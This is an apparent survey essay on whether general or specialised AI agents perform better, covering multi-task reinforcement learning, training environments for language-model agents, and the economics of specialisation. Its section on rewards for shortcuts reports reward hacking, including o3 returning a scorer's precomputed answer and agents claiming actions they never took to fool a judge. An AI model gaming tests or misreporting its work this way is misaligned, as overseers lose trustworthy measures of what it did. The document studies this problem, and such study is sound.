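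In one study, larger networks had fewer gradient conflicts, and enlarging the part that predicts rewards accounted for about 60% of the method's improvement. But size helps only with a suitable design, and enlarging a standard network made it perform worse.

Another option is to let tasks use different parts of the network. Pu and colleagues got their largest improvement from a *mixture of experts*, which sends each input to a few of several smaller networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Mixture-of-World Models* uses separate modules for tasks that look and behave differently. These designs reduce interference between tasks by letting parts of the generalist specialise.

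*Distillation* avoids much of the problem by training a specialist on each task first, then training one network to imitate them all. The specialists do the exploring, and the network learns from their actions, so it doesn't matter how many points each game awards. But this still requires training every specialist, and a network that only imitates them will rarely do much better than they did.

### Atari and Gato

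Early multi-task agents fell far behind specialists. In 2018, DeepMind trained its IMPALA agent on 57 Atari games, using either one network per game or one network for all of them, with the same amount of play per game. The specialists' median score was about 192% of a human player's, while the shared network's was about 60%. DeepMind researchers then added PopArt, which puts the games' rewards on a common scale. The shared network's median rose to about 110%, which showed that differences in reward scale had caused much of the gap.

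DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, learned 604 tasks by imitating recordings, mostly of specialist agents. The tasks included playing games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato scored more than half as well as the relevant expert on over 450 of them. That breadth is impressive, but half an expert's score is a low standard for any single task. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, compared with 44 for a version trained only on Atari. Also in 2022, Google researchers trained one network on recordings of 41 Atari games. It reached about 126% of human performance overall, but single-game specialists did better.

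More recent agents have come closer to matching specialists. Pu and colleagues report that their mixture-of-experts agent, which learned from its own play instead of from recordings, performed about as well as single-task agents across 26 Atari games, 18 control tasks and four text-based games.

### Two hundred control tasks

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) describes Newt, an agent trained on 200 tasks, including walking, handling objects and playing arcade games. Newt receives a written instruction for each task, learns a world model and uses it to plan. For comparison, the researchers trained 200 specialists with the algorithm that Newt builds on. The table gives average scores, where 1 is the maximum.

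| Tasks | Newt, 500,000 steps per task | Specialists, 500,000 steps each | Specialists, 5 million steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mostly robots handling objects (ManiSkill3, 36 tasks) | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Simple two-dimensional physics (Box2D, 8 tasks) | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Atari (27 tasks) | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The comparison gives Newt an advantage, because it also learned from 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, recorded from the fully trained specialists. They may explain why Newt led early on in some groups of tasks. After 100,000 steps per task, for example, it scored 0.52 on the ManiSkill3 tasks, compared with 0.36 for the specialists. Hansen and colleagues suspect that Newt did badly where tasks have little in common, as is the case for many Atari games.

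Training on many tasks did help Newt with new ones. On 20 tasks it had never encountered, Newt scored 0.19 without further training, while an untrained agent scored 0.01. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, Newt scored 0.87 and the other agent scored 0.48.

A larger network improved Newt's scores, but only up to a point. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the best network size depends on the number of tasks. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that what a network learns to represent matters more than its size. They tested a standard algorithm on a simulated humanoid and found that enlarging its network had almost no effect on performance. Training the network to predict what would happen next improved performance at every size.

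Their own multi-task agent makes such predictions but does not plan. It matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks, so part of Newt's deficit probably comes from its design rather than the number of tasks. The agent was compared only with Newt, not with specialists, so we can't tell how much of the gap the better design would close.

### Tasks that share a body

A generalist can do better than specialists when its tasks have more in common. Nauman and colleagues trained one agent on 20 tasks for a simulated humanoid with hands. It outperformed strong specialists and needed about half as many steps per task to match the best of them. The specialists stopped improving once their networks reached about 64 million parameters, while multi-task networks were still improving beyond 250 million. In a related experiment, adding training tasks improved performance on the original ones, especially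 in the largest networks.

Liu and colleagues explain why shared physics should help. Tasks may require opposite actions, but a given action has the same physical effect whatever the robot is trying to do. If learning the physics takes D steps and learning one task's rewards takes R, then K tasks require

K · (D + R) steps for separate learners, and D + K · R for a shared world model.

With D = 100,000, R = 5,000 and nine tasks, the separate learners need 945,000 steps and the shared model needs 145,000. When the researchers tested the idea with a humanoid, average scores on eight tasks rose as they increased the number of training tasks from one to four to nine. Their 16-million-parameter network outperformed Nauman and colleagues' billion-parameter agent on most humanoid tasks. It did worse on a difficult sitting task, perhaps because contact between parts of the robot's own body is hard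 to predict.

The formula probably exaggerates the advantage of a world model, because it assumes that agents without one share nothing between tasks. Nauman and colleagues' agent has no world model, but it still benefited from extra tasks.

Shared bodies can't fully explain these wins, since Nauman and colleagues also got good results on a set of tasks with 12 different robot bodies. Scale has removed the gap for some collections of tasks, but not yet for the 200 tasks that Newt learned.

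### Racing on unfamiliar tracks

Drone racing is a good test of what an agent loses by being general, because small differences in control affect speed and a single mistake can destroy the drone. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on many simulated tracks at once. Software generated each track by drawing a smooth loop and placing gates along it. When the agent's reward on a track stopped changing, a new track usually replaced it.

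The researchers then timed the agent on four human-designed tracks it had not trained on and compared it with four specialists, each trained on one of those tracks.

| Track | Generalist's lap (seconds) | Specialist's lap (seconds) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 | 2.55 | 15% |
| BigS | 4.51 | 4.10 | 10% |
| Kidney | 3.20 | 2.34 | 37% |
| SplitS | 5.14 | 4.70 | 9% |

Green and colleagues report that the generalist's speed was 14.5% lower on average than the specialists', and its laps took about 18% longer. On a wider set of unfamiliar tracks, the generalist succeeded 69.8% of the time and the specialists never did. The generalist also completed all four tracks with a real drone, though its laps took about 7% longer than in simulation.

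Each specialist seems to have memorised a single flight path. When the researchers added a gate directly on its usual path, one specialist flew through the gate and then crashed, even though it had no need to change course. Another turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track, because its training track had begun with a turn in that direction.

The type of variety mattered too. Placing gates at random instead of along smooth loops halved the generalist's best score on a measure that combines success and speed. Many random tracks are impossible to fly, or the agent learns very little from them.

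The generalist lost its disadvantage when the researchers continued training it on a single track. It reached lower lap times than a specialist trained from scratch, in 23% as many training rounds, not counting its original training. The network was clearly capable of specialist speed, and starting with general training was a better way to reach it than practising one track from the beginning.

### Picking up unfamiliar objects

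Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started with a robot model that was already general. The model turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and it could pick up household objects in a simulated home about 30% of the time. The researchers gave it further training on between one and 144 tasks, each combining an object with a scene. They compared three methods:

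- imitating the model's own successful attempts
- learning to score possible actions, then choosing the best of 32 suggestions from the unchanged model
- learning to score actions, then training the model to prefer those with high scores.

Models trained on a single task did slightly better on average than models trained on many when tested on the training tasks, but worse on new tasks. Training on one task often made the model worse at picking up other objects. Training on many tasks with the two methods that scored actions raised success by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes, and by up to 39 points for unfamiliar objects. Imitating successes helped much less.

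The robot learned more from practising with new objects than from practising in new scenes. Practising with one object in 16 scenes hardly helped it pick up other objects. Practising with many objects, each in a single scene, helped with both new objects and new scenes. A different object often needs a different grip, while a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees. Similarly, agents in Banyan learned more about recipes when their structure varied.

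Training on many tasks still hurt performance on some tasks. After training on 144 tasks with the third method, the robot picked up wine bottles only 12% of the time, far below its original success rate. With the second method, which leaves the model unchanged, it succeeded 44% of the time. On another, more varied set of tasks, variety mainly reduced forgetting.

### Equal data, equal compute or equal size?

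Claims about whether generalists or specialists perform better often conflict because researchers hold different things equal. Suppose there are 20 tasks and each specialist trains for a million steps. If data per task is equal, the generalist also trains for a million steps on each task, or 20 million in total. If compute is equal, training the generalist takes as much computation as training all 20 specialists combined. If size is equal, the generalist has one network as large as a single specialist's, while the specialists have 20 in total.

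When specialists and generalists get equal data per task, the results are mixed. Specialists won clearly on Newt's 200 tasks and narrowly in robot manipulation, but the generalist won on the humanoid tasks. The drone comparison doesn't belong in this group because only the specialists had practised on the test tracks.

The evidence on equal compute is less direct, because the studies mostly report how much training each agent used instead of fixing the amount in advance. On the humanoid tasks, Nauman and colleagues' agent matched the best specialists with one fortieth as many weight updates, but each update used four times as many examples, so the reduction in compute was probably smaller. In robot manipulation, joint training on 16 tasks took about a third as many updates as 16 separate runs to achieve similar improvements.

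Newt also seems to use compute less efficiently than the specialists. Its training takes 4.6 days on two GPUs, or about 220 GPU-hours. Fully training the 200 specialists took about 1,300 hours on the same type of GPU, so reaching 500,000 steps per task should have taken them roughly 130 hours. At that point they scored higher than Newt, without any demonstrations to learn from.

On nine humanoid tasks, Nauman and colleagues' multi-task agent beat specialists of the same size at every network size they tried, even though it had to fit all nine tasks into a network that each specialist could devote to one. A version with a separate output layer for each task beat the specialists only above a certain size, so how a network shares its capacity between tasks can matter as much as its total capacity.

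## Which training environments make language-model agents general?

Multi-task agents do best when their tasks share something, such as a body or physics. Language-model agents start with far more knowledge they can use across tasks, because they learn from vast amounts of text before they act as agents. Later training in simulated worlds can add to this breadth or damage it.

### Text prediction as a task environment

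A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of documents. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss in bits is

−log₂ p

and training lowers the average loss over all the documents. Nobody has to list the tasks. Suppose a page contains "17 × 24 = 408", and 408 is one token. A model that gives the answer a probability of 1% has a loss of 6.6 bits there, while a model that can multiply and gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01. Other passages reward translation, a knowledge of chemistry, or keeping track of what each character in a story knows. One set of weights has to handle all of them, whereas each of POET's robots trained on a single course.

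Many documents also introduce something new, such as an invented word or an unusual notation, and then use it. A model that learns it from the earlier lines predicts the later ones better, so text prediction favours in-context learning as well as stored knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-3, trained this way and released in 2020, could do many tasks from a few examples in its input.

Text prediction prepares a model less well for acting. The model learns to predict what people wrote next, but it isn't trained on the consequences of its own actions, and people rarely write down every click and failed attempt. Rare skills also have little effect on the average loss. A model may therefore make mistakes when processing a refund even if it can correctly describe how to do it.

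### Practice with checkable results

Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as equations with known answers or code that must pass tests. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets the score

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group of attempts. Training makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.

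If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. This kind of training therefore mostly strengthens what the model can already do some of the time, and can't teach it a better strategy that it never tries, however large the reward.

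Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran into this problem with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. It almost never completed the experiments in a simulated laboratory, even after extensive reinforcement learning, so the researchers had to train it to imitate expert demonstrations before using reinforcement learning. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting with easy tasks and raising the difficulty once the model solves at least 90% of the hardest tasks it is currently given.

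### A simulated computer shop

Researchers in this field use "environment" to mean a single simulated world or problem generator, so one agent's task environment may contain hundreds of such environments. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe one in *EnterpriseBench CoreCraft*, in which the agent works in customer support for a fictional online shop that sells computer parts. They work at Surge AI, which built the environment.

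The shop starts with more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranties and support tickets. Some records are incomplete, and some dates conflict. The agent has 23 tools for tasks such as searching orders, checking whether parts fit together and processing returns. A search returns at most ten results, with no warning when there are more. When a tool changes a record, later searches in the same attempt show the change.

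In one task, the agent has to check a customer's planned computer, find the part that doesn't fit, recommend a replacement and work out the new price. It can use the tools any number of times before writing a final response. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and another language model judges whether the response satisfies each item. In training, the reward is the share of items satisfied. In testing, the agent passes a task only if its response satisfies every item. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the shop, so a return processed in one attempt doesn't affect the records in another.

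Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on a single pass through 1,000 of these tasks. The model then performed better on 150 other tasks from the shop and on several outside tests.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Simple (using one function) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel (using several functions at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
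| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most impressive because its tasks include managing servers and grading students' work, which have little to do with selling computer parts.

### Large gains at home, small changes elsewhere

Training in one environment often affects performance there much more than in other environments. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models separately in each of five text environments and tested them in all five. The table gives results in percentage points for the larger model, with 7 billion parameters.

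| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The model gained an average of about 41 points in the environments it trained on and 3 points in the others, but the effect on the others varied widely. Training on SearchQA raised success in WebShop from 28.6% to 47.1%, because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction. Training on BabyAI lowered it from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on this list, which the other environments don't provide.

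Agents can train in a new environment without forgetting an earlier one. After training in WebShop, the model succeeded there 86.5% of the time, and after further training in TextCraft it succeeded in WebShop 86.3% of the time. Training in all five environments at once also gave consistently good results.

Liu and colleagues found that training in one environment mostly reduced performance in others. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the simulated laboratory (SciWorld) and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after it had imitated examples from every environment except Sokoban. The last two columns are in percentage points.

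| Training environment | Average length of state (characters) | Average steps per attempt | Change in that environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The imitation stage may help explain why this model's scores could fall further than those of the Qwen models. That stage had already trained the model in three of the four environments, so some of its starting scores reflected recent training.

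### Realism or demanding states?

Liu and colleagues conclude that training in an environment harms an agent's other abilities less when the states contain a lot of information and the tasks require extensive planning. They measure information by the length of the state description and planning by the number of steps an attempt takes. SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both measures, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld has shorter state descriptions. Realism seems to matter less, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld simulates a home.

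They call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive, and many other explanations could fit the results from four environments equally well. The planning measure is also crude. It counts failed attempts as 50 steps, the maximum, so an environment can score high just because the model usually fails there.

Another possible explanation is that the more a model learns in one environment, the more it forgets elsewhere. To test this, the researchers trained longer on Sokoban, until the model had gained 68.4 points there. Its average loss elsewhere rose to 4.7 points, about the same as after training on WebShop, where the model gained much less, and still smaller than after training on ALFWorld. The size of the gain therefore affects how much the model forgets, but doesn't fully explain it.

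The researchers also added irrelevant text to the states in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the text could mention a monitor showing a shopping page. For the model in the table, the added text raised combined success in the other three environments by 33% after training on WebShop, 7% after ALFWorld and 6% after Sokoban. This is better evidence than the comparison between environments because the tasks stayed the same. But it shows only that practice at ignoring distractions helps, and adding useful information might have a different effect.

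After training on ALFWorld, the model succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with step-by-step reasoning before each action and 1.0% without it. Reasoning made much less difference in ALFWorld itself. An agent can apparently learn a narrow set of reactions that works well in its training environment but not in others.

Mehta and colleagues instead credit the quality, variety and realism of their computer shop. They trained in only that environment and did not compare it with a less realistic version, so they can't tell which of its features helped. The shop also has both properties that Liu and colleagues emphasise, since a single question may require the agent to connect orders, warranties and compatibility rules over many steps. ALFWorld is also a weak test of realism, because it uses the vocabulary of a real home but has little of the clutter.

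One of the two studies measures how much performance a small model loses in unrelated environments, and the other how much a large model gains on tests that mostly involve similar tools. Their results are compatible if realistic work helps mainly because it is complicated. An experiment could test this by making an environment more realistic without changing the amount of information or the number of steps.

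### Adding more environments

Zeng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that more environments help. They wrote 400 problem generators by hand, for tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and integrating functions, and the model must answer each problem without running code. They trained four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 generators, then tested them on 50 others. Every model did better on the new problems when it had trained on more generators. One generator can produce unlimited problems, so the improvement did not come from more data of the same kind.

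Training with all 400 generators improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by an average of 3.4 points on six outside tests of mathematics, coding and logic. Continuing its original training added only 0.5 points, with more than three times the computation. The larger gain is still modest, but the model had already stopped improving on a large and varied set of problems. These were questions with a single answer, though, not long tasks with tools.

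Varying the tasks within an environment can also help. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on different mixtures of ALFWorld's household tasks, with the same amount of data each time. An agent trained only to pick things up and put them down succeeded at that task 63% of the time. An agent trained on four other kinds of task, such as heating and cooling objects, succeeded at it 82% of the time, probably because those tasks also involve fetching and placing objects. An agent trained on the largest mixture, which added the original task and one more, succeeded 76% of the time.

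More environments can make agents worse when they have to work from images. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, drew on a pool of 200 visual environments and kept total computation fixed. Adding environments did not steadily improve performance and sometimes lowered it. Training one model on the whole mixture instead of one model per environment lowered the average score from 48.4 to 43.2 with images, but only from 70.4 to 69.5 with text versions of the same tasks. A set of 30 environments, chosen to cover many abilities with little conflict between them, worked better than the full pool. Part of the problem may be that the model gets less practice in each environment as the number grows.

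*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a single learning method works across 36 environments. Most of the methods it tests rewrite an agent's instructions or code after practice, without changing the model's weights. The best method added 8 points on six environments but only 3 points on all 36. The two experiments used different models, so the number of environments may not fully explain the drop. Among the 36, each method helped a lot in a few environments and had little effect or did harm in many others. Choosing the best of four methods for each environment would have added 8.3 points, although choosing the winners after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit. The study measures how widely each method works, and it doesn't show that varied training makes a model less general.

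### The supply of environments

Environments used to take a lot of expert work to build, but language models can now write many of them. Zhang and colleagues generated theirs for an average of $4.12 each. *EnvSched* (2026) lists systems that have produced 85, 191 and 1,000 environments with tools. The smallest collection, from *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), improved Qwen3 models by up to 15% on a test of function use and 8.6% on a test with real-world tools. Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier projects that often used five times as many environments. Xu's team took more care than those projects to make requests sound natural, for example by leaving out details that a person would expect the agent to work out.

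Combining existing parts can produce many more environments. *CompoWorld* (2026) builds environments from reusable services. Twenty services can form 1,140 sets of three, but an agent that has learned all 20 may find little new in most of the sets. In *CompoWorld*, training on as few as 100 examples improved a Qwen3.6 model on four tests. Each example came from a different environment, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more environments from that of more examples.

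Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, suggest a stricter way to count environments. An environment is new only if its rules change, such as which actions are available or what those actions do. New goals in the same world are only new tasks. Two environments with different code count as the same if an agent can't tell them apart by acting in them. They argue that only changes in the rules teach an agent to adapt to unfamiliar worlds, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

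How well environments suit the learner also matters. *EnvHarness* (2026) reports that coding environments altered to target a model's weaknesses helped it more than the same number of unaltered or automatically generated ones. The model kept written notes on the skills it had learned, and its weights did not change.

### Mathematics, code and puzzles

Mathematics seems unusually useful for training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares training on mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning by calculating the minimum accuracy a model should reach in each subject. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in all the other subjects, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. The other subjects helped each other less, and training on some of them worsened results in mathematics.

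Training on code has had mixed effects on performance in mathematics. One study described in Luo and colleagues' survey found that training only on code lowered performance in mathematics by 3.3%. But in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B improved more on mathematics tests after training on 20,000 artificial coding problems of four kinds than on 25,000 real ones from programming contests. The kind of coding problem therefore matters, but it is unclear whether variety or source made the difference, because the two sets differed in both.

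Models seem to need direct training on logic and puzzles to do well at them. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but only about 30% after training on most other subjects. Training on other subjects hardly improved its puzzle scores. Luo and colleagues' survey describes more helpful transfer between puzzles and mathematics, so how much other training helps probably depends on the puzzles and the model.

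The training method matters too. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples in mathematics, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The model's scores on four outside tests of mathematical reasoning improved only in the reinforcement stage. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that imitation can even be harmful. When an agent first imitated solutions from one text environment, its performance soon collapsed during reinforcement learning in another.

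### Did training teach the skill?

A model can improve on an outside test because training taught it something new or made it use an old skill more often. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Chat requests contain little mathematics, so the model probably had most of the skills it needed before this training. This explanation also fits the hypothesis in *When Domains Interact* that logic and puzzles need separate training because they are rare in the text that models learn from.

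The Toolathlon results also suggest that much of the gain came from existing skills. Mehta and colleagues ran every task three times. With training, the share of tasks the model solved at least once rose from 29.6% to 35.2%, while the share it solved every time nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%. After training, a single attempt succeeded 25.6% of the time, still below the 29.6% the model achieved with three tries before training. Most of the improvement was in reliability, which is valuable in an agent but different from learning to do new things.

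Researchers can test whether an agent is learning an environment's rules or relying on prior knowledge by making that knowledge misleading. Zhang and colleagues changed the descriptions in some of their AutoEnv worlds without changing the rules, so that poison might restore health and water might reduce it, and performance fell by 68.8%. The agents had relied heavily on what words usually mean, so a high score in the original version was weak evidence that they could discover rules by experiment.

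A test may also resemble the training. τ²-Bench Retail involves customer service with a shop's database, much like the simulated computer shop, so improvement there is weaker evidence of generality than improvement on Toolathlon. Zeng and colleagues drew their 50 test generators from the same collection as their training generators, though they also used outside tests. Training on a similar environment doesn't always help, however. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms, but training on ALFWorld reduced success in SciWorld more than training on Sokoban or WebShop did. The most convincing tests would use unfamiliar tools and rules as well as unfamiliar subjects.

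### Rewards for shortcuts

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, even if the designer did not intend it. A coding agent may write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a faster program, had cheated by finding and returning the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. Training in an environment with such a flaw favours agents that specialise in exploiting it, however varied the tasks are.

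Scores from another language model are especially prone to this problem. If the judge reads only the agent's final message, it may not be able to tell an agent that processed a return from one that only says it did. Detailed checklists help only if someone checks their items against the records. Wang and Ammanabrolu compared several rewards for fixing software. Using tests written by two language models as the reward raised the agent's score from 4% to between 7% and 9%, while rewarding the share of real tests it passed raised the score to 22%. Part of that advantage may arise because the evaluation also used the share of tests passed. Rewarding the agent only when it passed every real test hardly helped, because it almost never did.

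Making a reward easier to earn can help the model learn, but it can also create new shortcuts. For example, an agent that gets credit for each test it passes may learn to pass the easy ones without fixing the bug.

Automatic checks can remove some faulty environments before training. In AutoEnv, Zhang and colleagues had a weaker and a stronger model attempt each world, and discarded the world if the weaker model consistently scored higher. Only 65 of 100 worlds passed this and the other checks. But the comparison can't detect a flaw that the stronger model exploits better, because the stronger model still scores higher.

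Training in more environments makes a shortcut less useful if each environment has different flaws. If many of them share a flaw, such as a judge that accepts the agent's claims without checking them, the agent can use the same shortcut in all of them. This habit may carry over to new tasks as readily as any useful skill.

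## When should a competitive market reward general systems?

Training can make a model general, but customers may still prefer a narrower product that does their one job better or more cheaply. Economists since Adam Smith have studied the same choice between general and specialized workers, and much of their reasoning also applies to machines.

### The division of labour

In Smith's pin factory, one worker draws out the wire, another straightens it and a third cuts it. Each becomes faster at their one operation than someone who makes whole pins. Smith thought the size of the market limited how far workers could specialize, since nobody can make a living from cutting wire unless enough people want pins.

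Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, claim that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialisation more than the size of the market does. A large city has many pediatricians with similar skills, so it has enough patients for each to concentrate on a few diseases. Most don't, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take a sick child to several doctors. Some pediatricians do specialise in liver disease or cancer, which take far more knowledge to detect and treat.

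In one version of their model, n workers divide the tasks equally, so a larger team means narrower jobs. Net output per worker is

y = A · H^γ · n^θ − λ · n^β

where A is the level of technology and H is general knowledge. The first term is the benefit of specialising and the second is the cost of coordination, which eventually grows faster because β is larger than θ. The best team size is

n* = [θ · A · H^γ / (β · λ)]^(1/(β − θ))

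Suppose A · H^γ is 10, θ is 0.5, and β and λ are both 1. The best team then has 25 members who each produce a net 25 units, compared with 9 for someone working alone. In a team of 100, coordination uses up everything the team produces. Doubling λ cuts the best size to about six, while doubling A · H^γ raises it to 100. Becker and Murphy use the effect of raising A · H^γ to explain why specialisation grew along with knowledge. Probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, but over 75% of American physicians were by about 1990.

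Specialising probably benefits AI less than it benefits people. People have to learn and work in the same limited hours, so a narrower job leaves more practice for each task, but developers can train a model once and copy it freely. The case for specialised AI therefore depends more on lower running costs, since a small model needs less computation per task, and on any performance lost by making a model general.

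Coordinating specialists still takes work, because a person or program has to decide which one gets each request, pass on the details and check that the results fit together. The research group Epoch AI, in *The future of AI*, suggests that a similar problem could limit automated research, because even millions of AI researchers would have to divide their work and recombine it.

*Comparative advantage* is another reason to specialise. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on legal work. This protects slow typists more than specialised models, because an operator can run another copy of the general model on the same hardware. A translation model that translates less text per hour of computing than the general model, at no higher quality, has no role unless the general model's owner limits supply or charges a large markup.

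### What general systems save

A general system spreads its development cost over many uses. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and serves 1,000 equally important uses, each has to cover only $1 million. Training for one use can also improve performance on others, as it did for simulated humanoids that learned several tasks with the same body. And when demand changes, a company can apply a general system to whatever customers now want, but it may have to write off a specialized one.

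These savings shrink when the uses have little in common, and flexibility is worth little to a buyer with a large and stable workload.

### A break-even example

The following figures are illustrative. A firm can pay a general model 1 cent per task, or spend $2 million building a specialist that does the task equally well for 0.2 cents. If F is the cost of building the specialist, and g and s are the costs per task of the general model and the specialist, the firm breaks even after

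N = F / (g − s) = $2,000,000 / $0.008 = 250 million tasks

Suppose there is an even chance that demand will vanish before the specialist is ready. To break even on average, the firm would then need 500 million tasks if demand lasts.

The calculation assumes that the general model's price stays at 1 cent. But Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If g falls at that rate and s stays the same, the saving disappears after

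t = ln(1 / 0.2) / ln 13 ≈ 0.63 years

or about seven and a half months. The saving averages only 0.3 cents over that time, so at a steady volume the specialist has to handle about 670 million tasks before the deadline. If it handles fewer, it never pays for itself.

Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A specialist is therefore a safer investment for a task that general models have handled well for years than for one they have only just learned.

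*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds much slower declines over 2025 and 2026. AI providers' posted prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens. The table applies each of these rates to the example.

| Yearly fall in the general model's price | When the saving disappears | Smallest steady volume that recovers $2 million |
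|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Any volume, given enough time |
| 2.1-fold | 26 months | 25 million tasks a month |
| 4.7-fold | 12.5 months | 54 million tasks a month |
| 13-fold | 7.5 months | 89 million tasks a month |
| 75-fold | 4.5 months | 151 million tasks a month |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) uses five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and the 13-fold figure tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. A firm with one unchanging task may save close to that much if it always switches to the cheapest adequate model, but a firm that keeps moving to models that reason at greater length may save little or nothing. Zhu's quality-adjusted rate is also uncertain, since it changes by 0.49 log points a year when the calculation leaves out benchmarks flagged because models may have seen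 the questions in training.

The example understates the specialist's savings, because its running cost would probably fall too. If both costs fall 13-fold a year, the specialist stays 80% cheaper, but the amount it saves per task also falls 13-fold a year. To save $2 million in total, it would have to handle at least 53 million tasks a month.

### Why computer chips became general, then specialised

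The same reasoning explains much of the history of computing. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare buying one specialised chip with spending the same money on a series of general chips, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if

P_s / P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

Here P_s / P_u is how many times faster the specialised chip is at the start, and r is ln(1 + λ), where λ is the yearly improvement in general chips. T is the number of years the specialised chip must last for the two options to cost the same. T rises when fewer buyers share the specialised chip's design cost, which the researchers estimate at about $30 million.

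General chips gave about 48% more performance per dollar each year from 2000 to 2004, but only 8% more from 2008 to 2013. A specialised chip 10 times as fast as a general one had to sell about 167,000 units to be worthwhile at the faster rate of improvement, but only 27,000 at the slower rate. The 27,000 figure is probably too low, because at that volume the formula implies that buyers would use the same chip for about 46 years. Still, slower progress in general chips makes specialised ones more attractive.

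A general product that improves by 48% a year takes about four years to close a fivefold gap in cost. At 8% a year it takes 21 years, and at 13-fold a year it takes seven and a half months. If general AI keeps getting cheaper at anything like the 13-fold rate, specialised systems have even less time to recoup their costs than specialised chips had around 2000. Specialised systems should become more common if progress slows.

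A slowdown can also reinforce itself. Sales of general chips fund the next generation, so buyers who switch to specialised chips reduce that funding. Thompson and Spanuth call this a *fragmenting cycle*. Buyers who switch are slow to return because they have to rewrite their software, which costs an estimated $11 per line of code.

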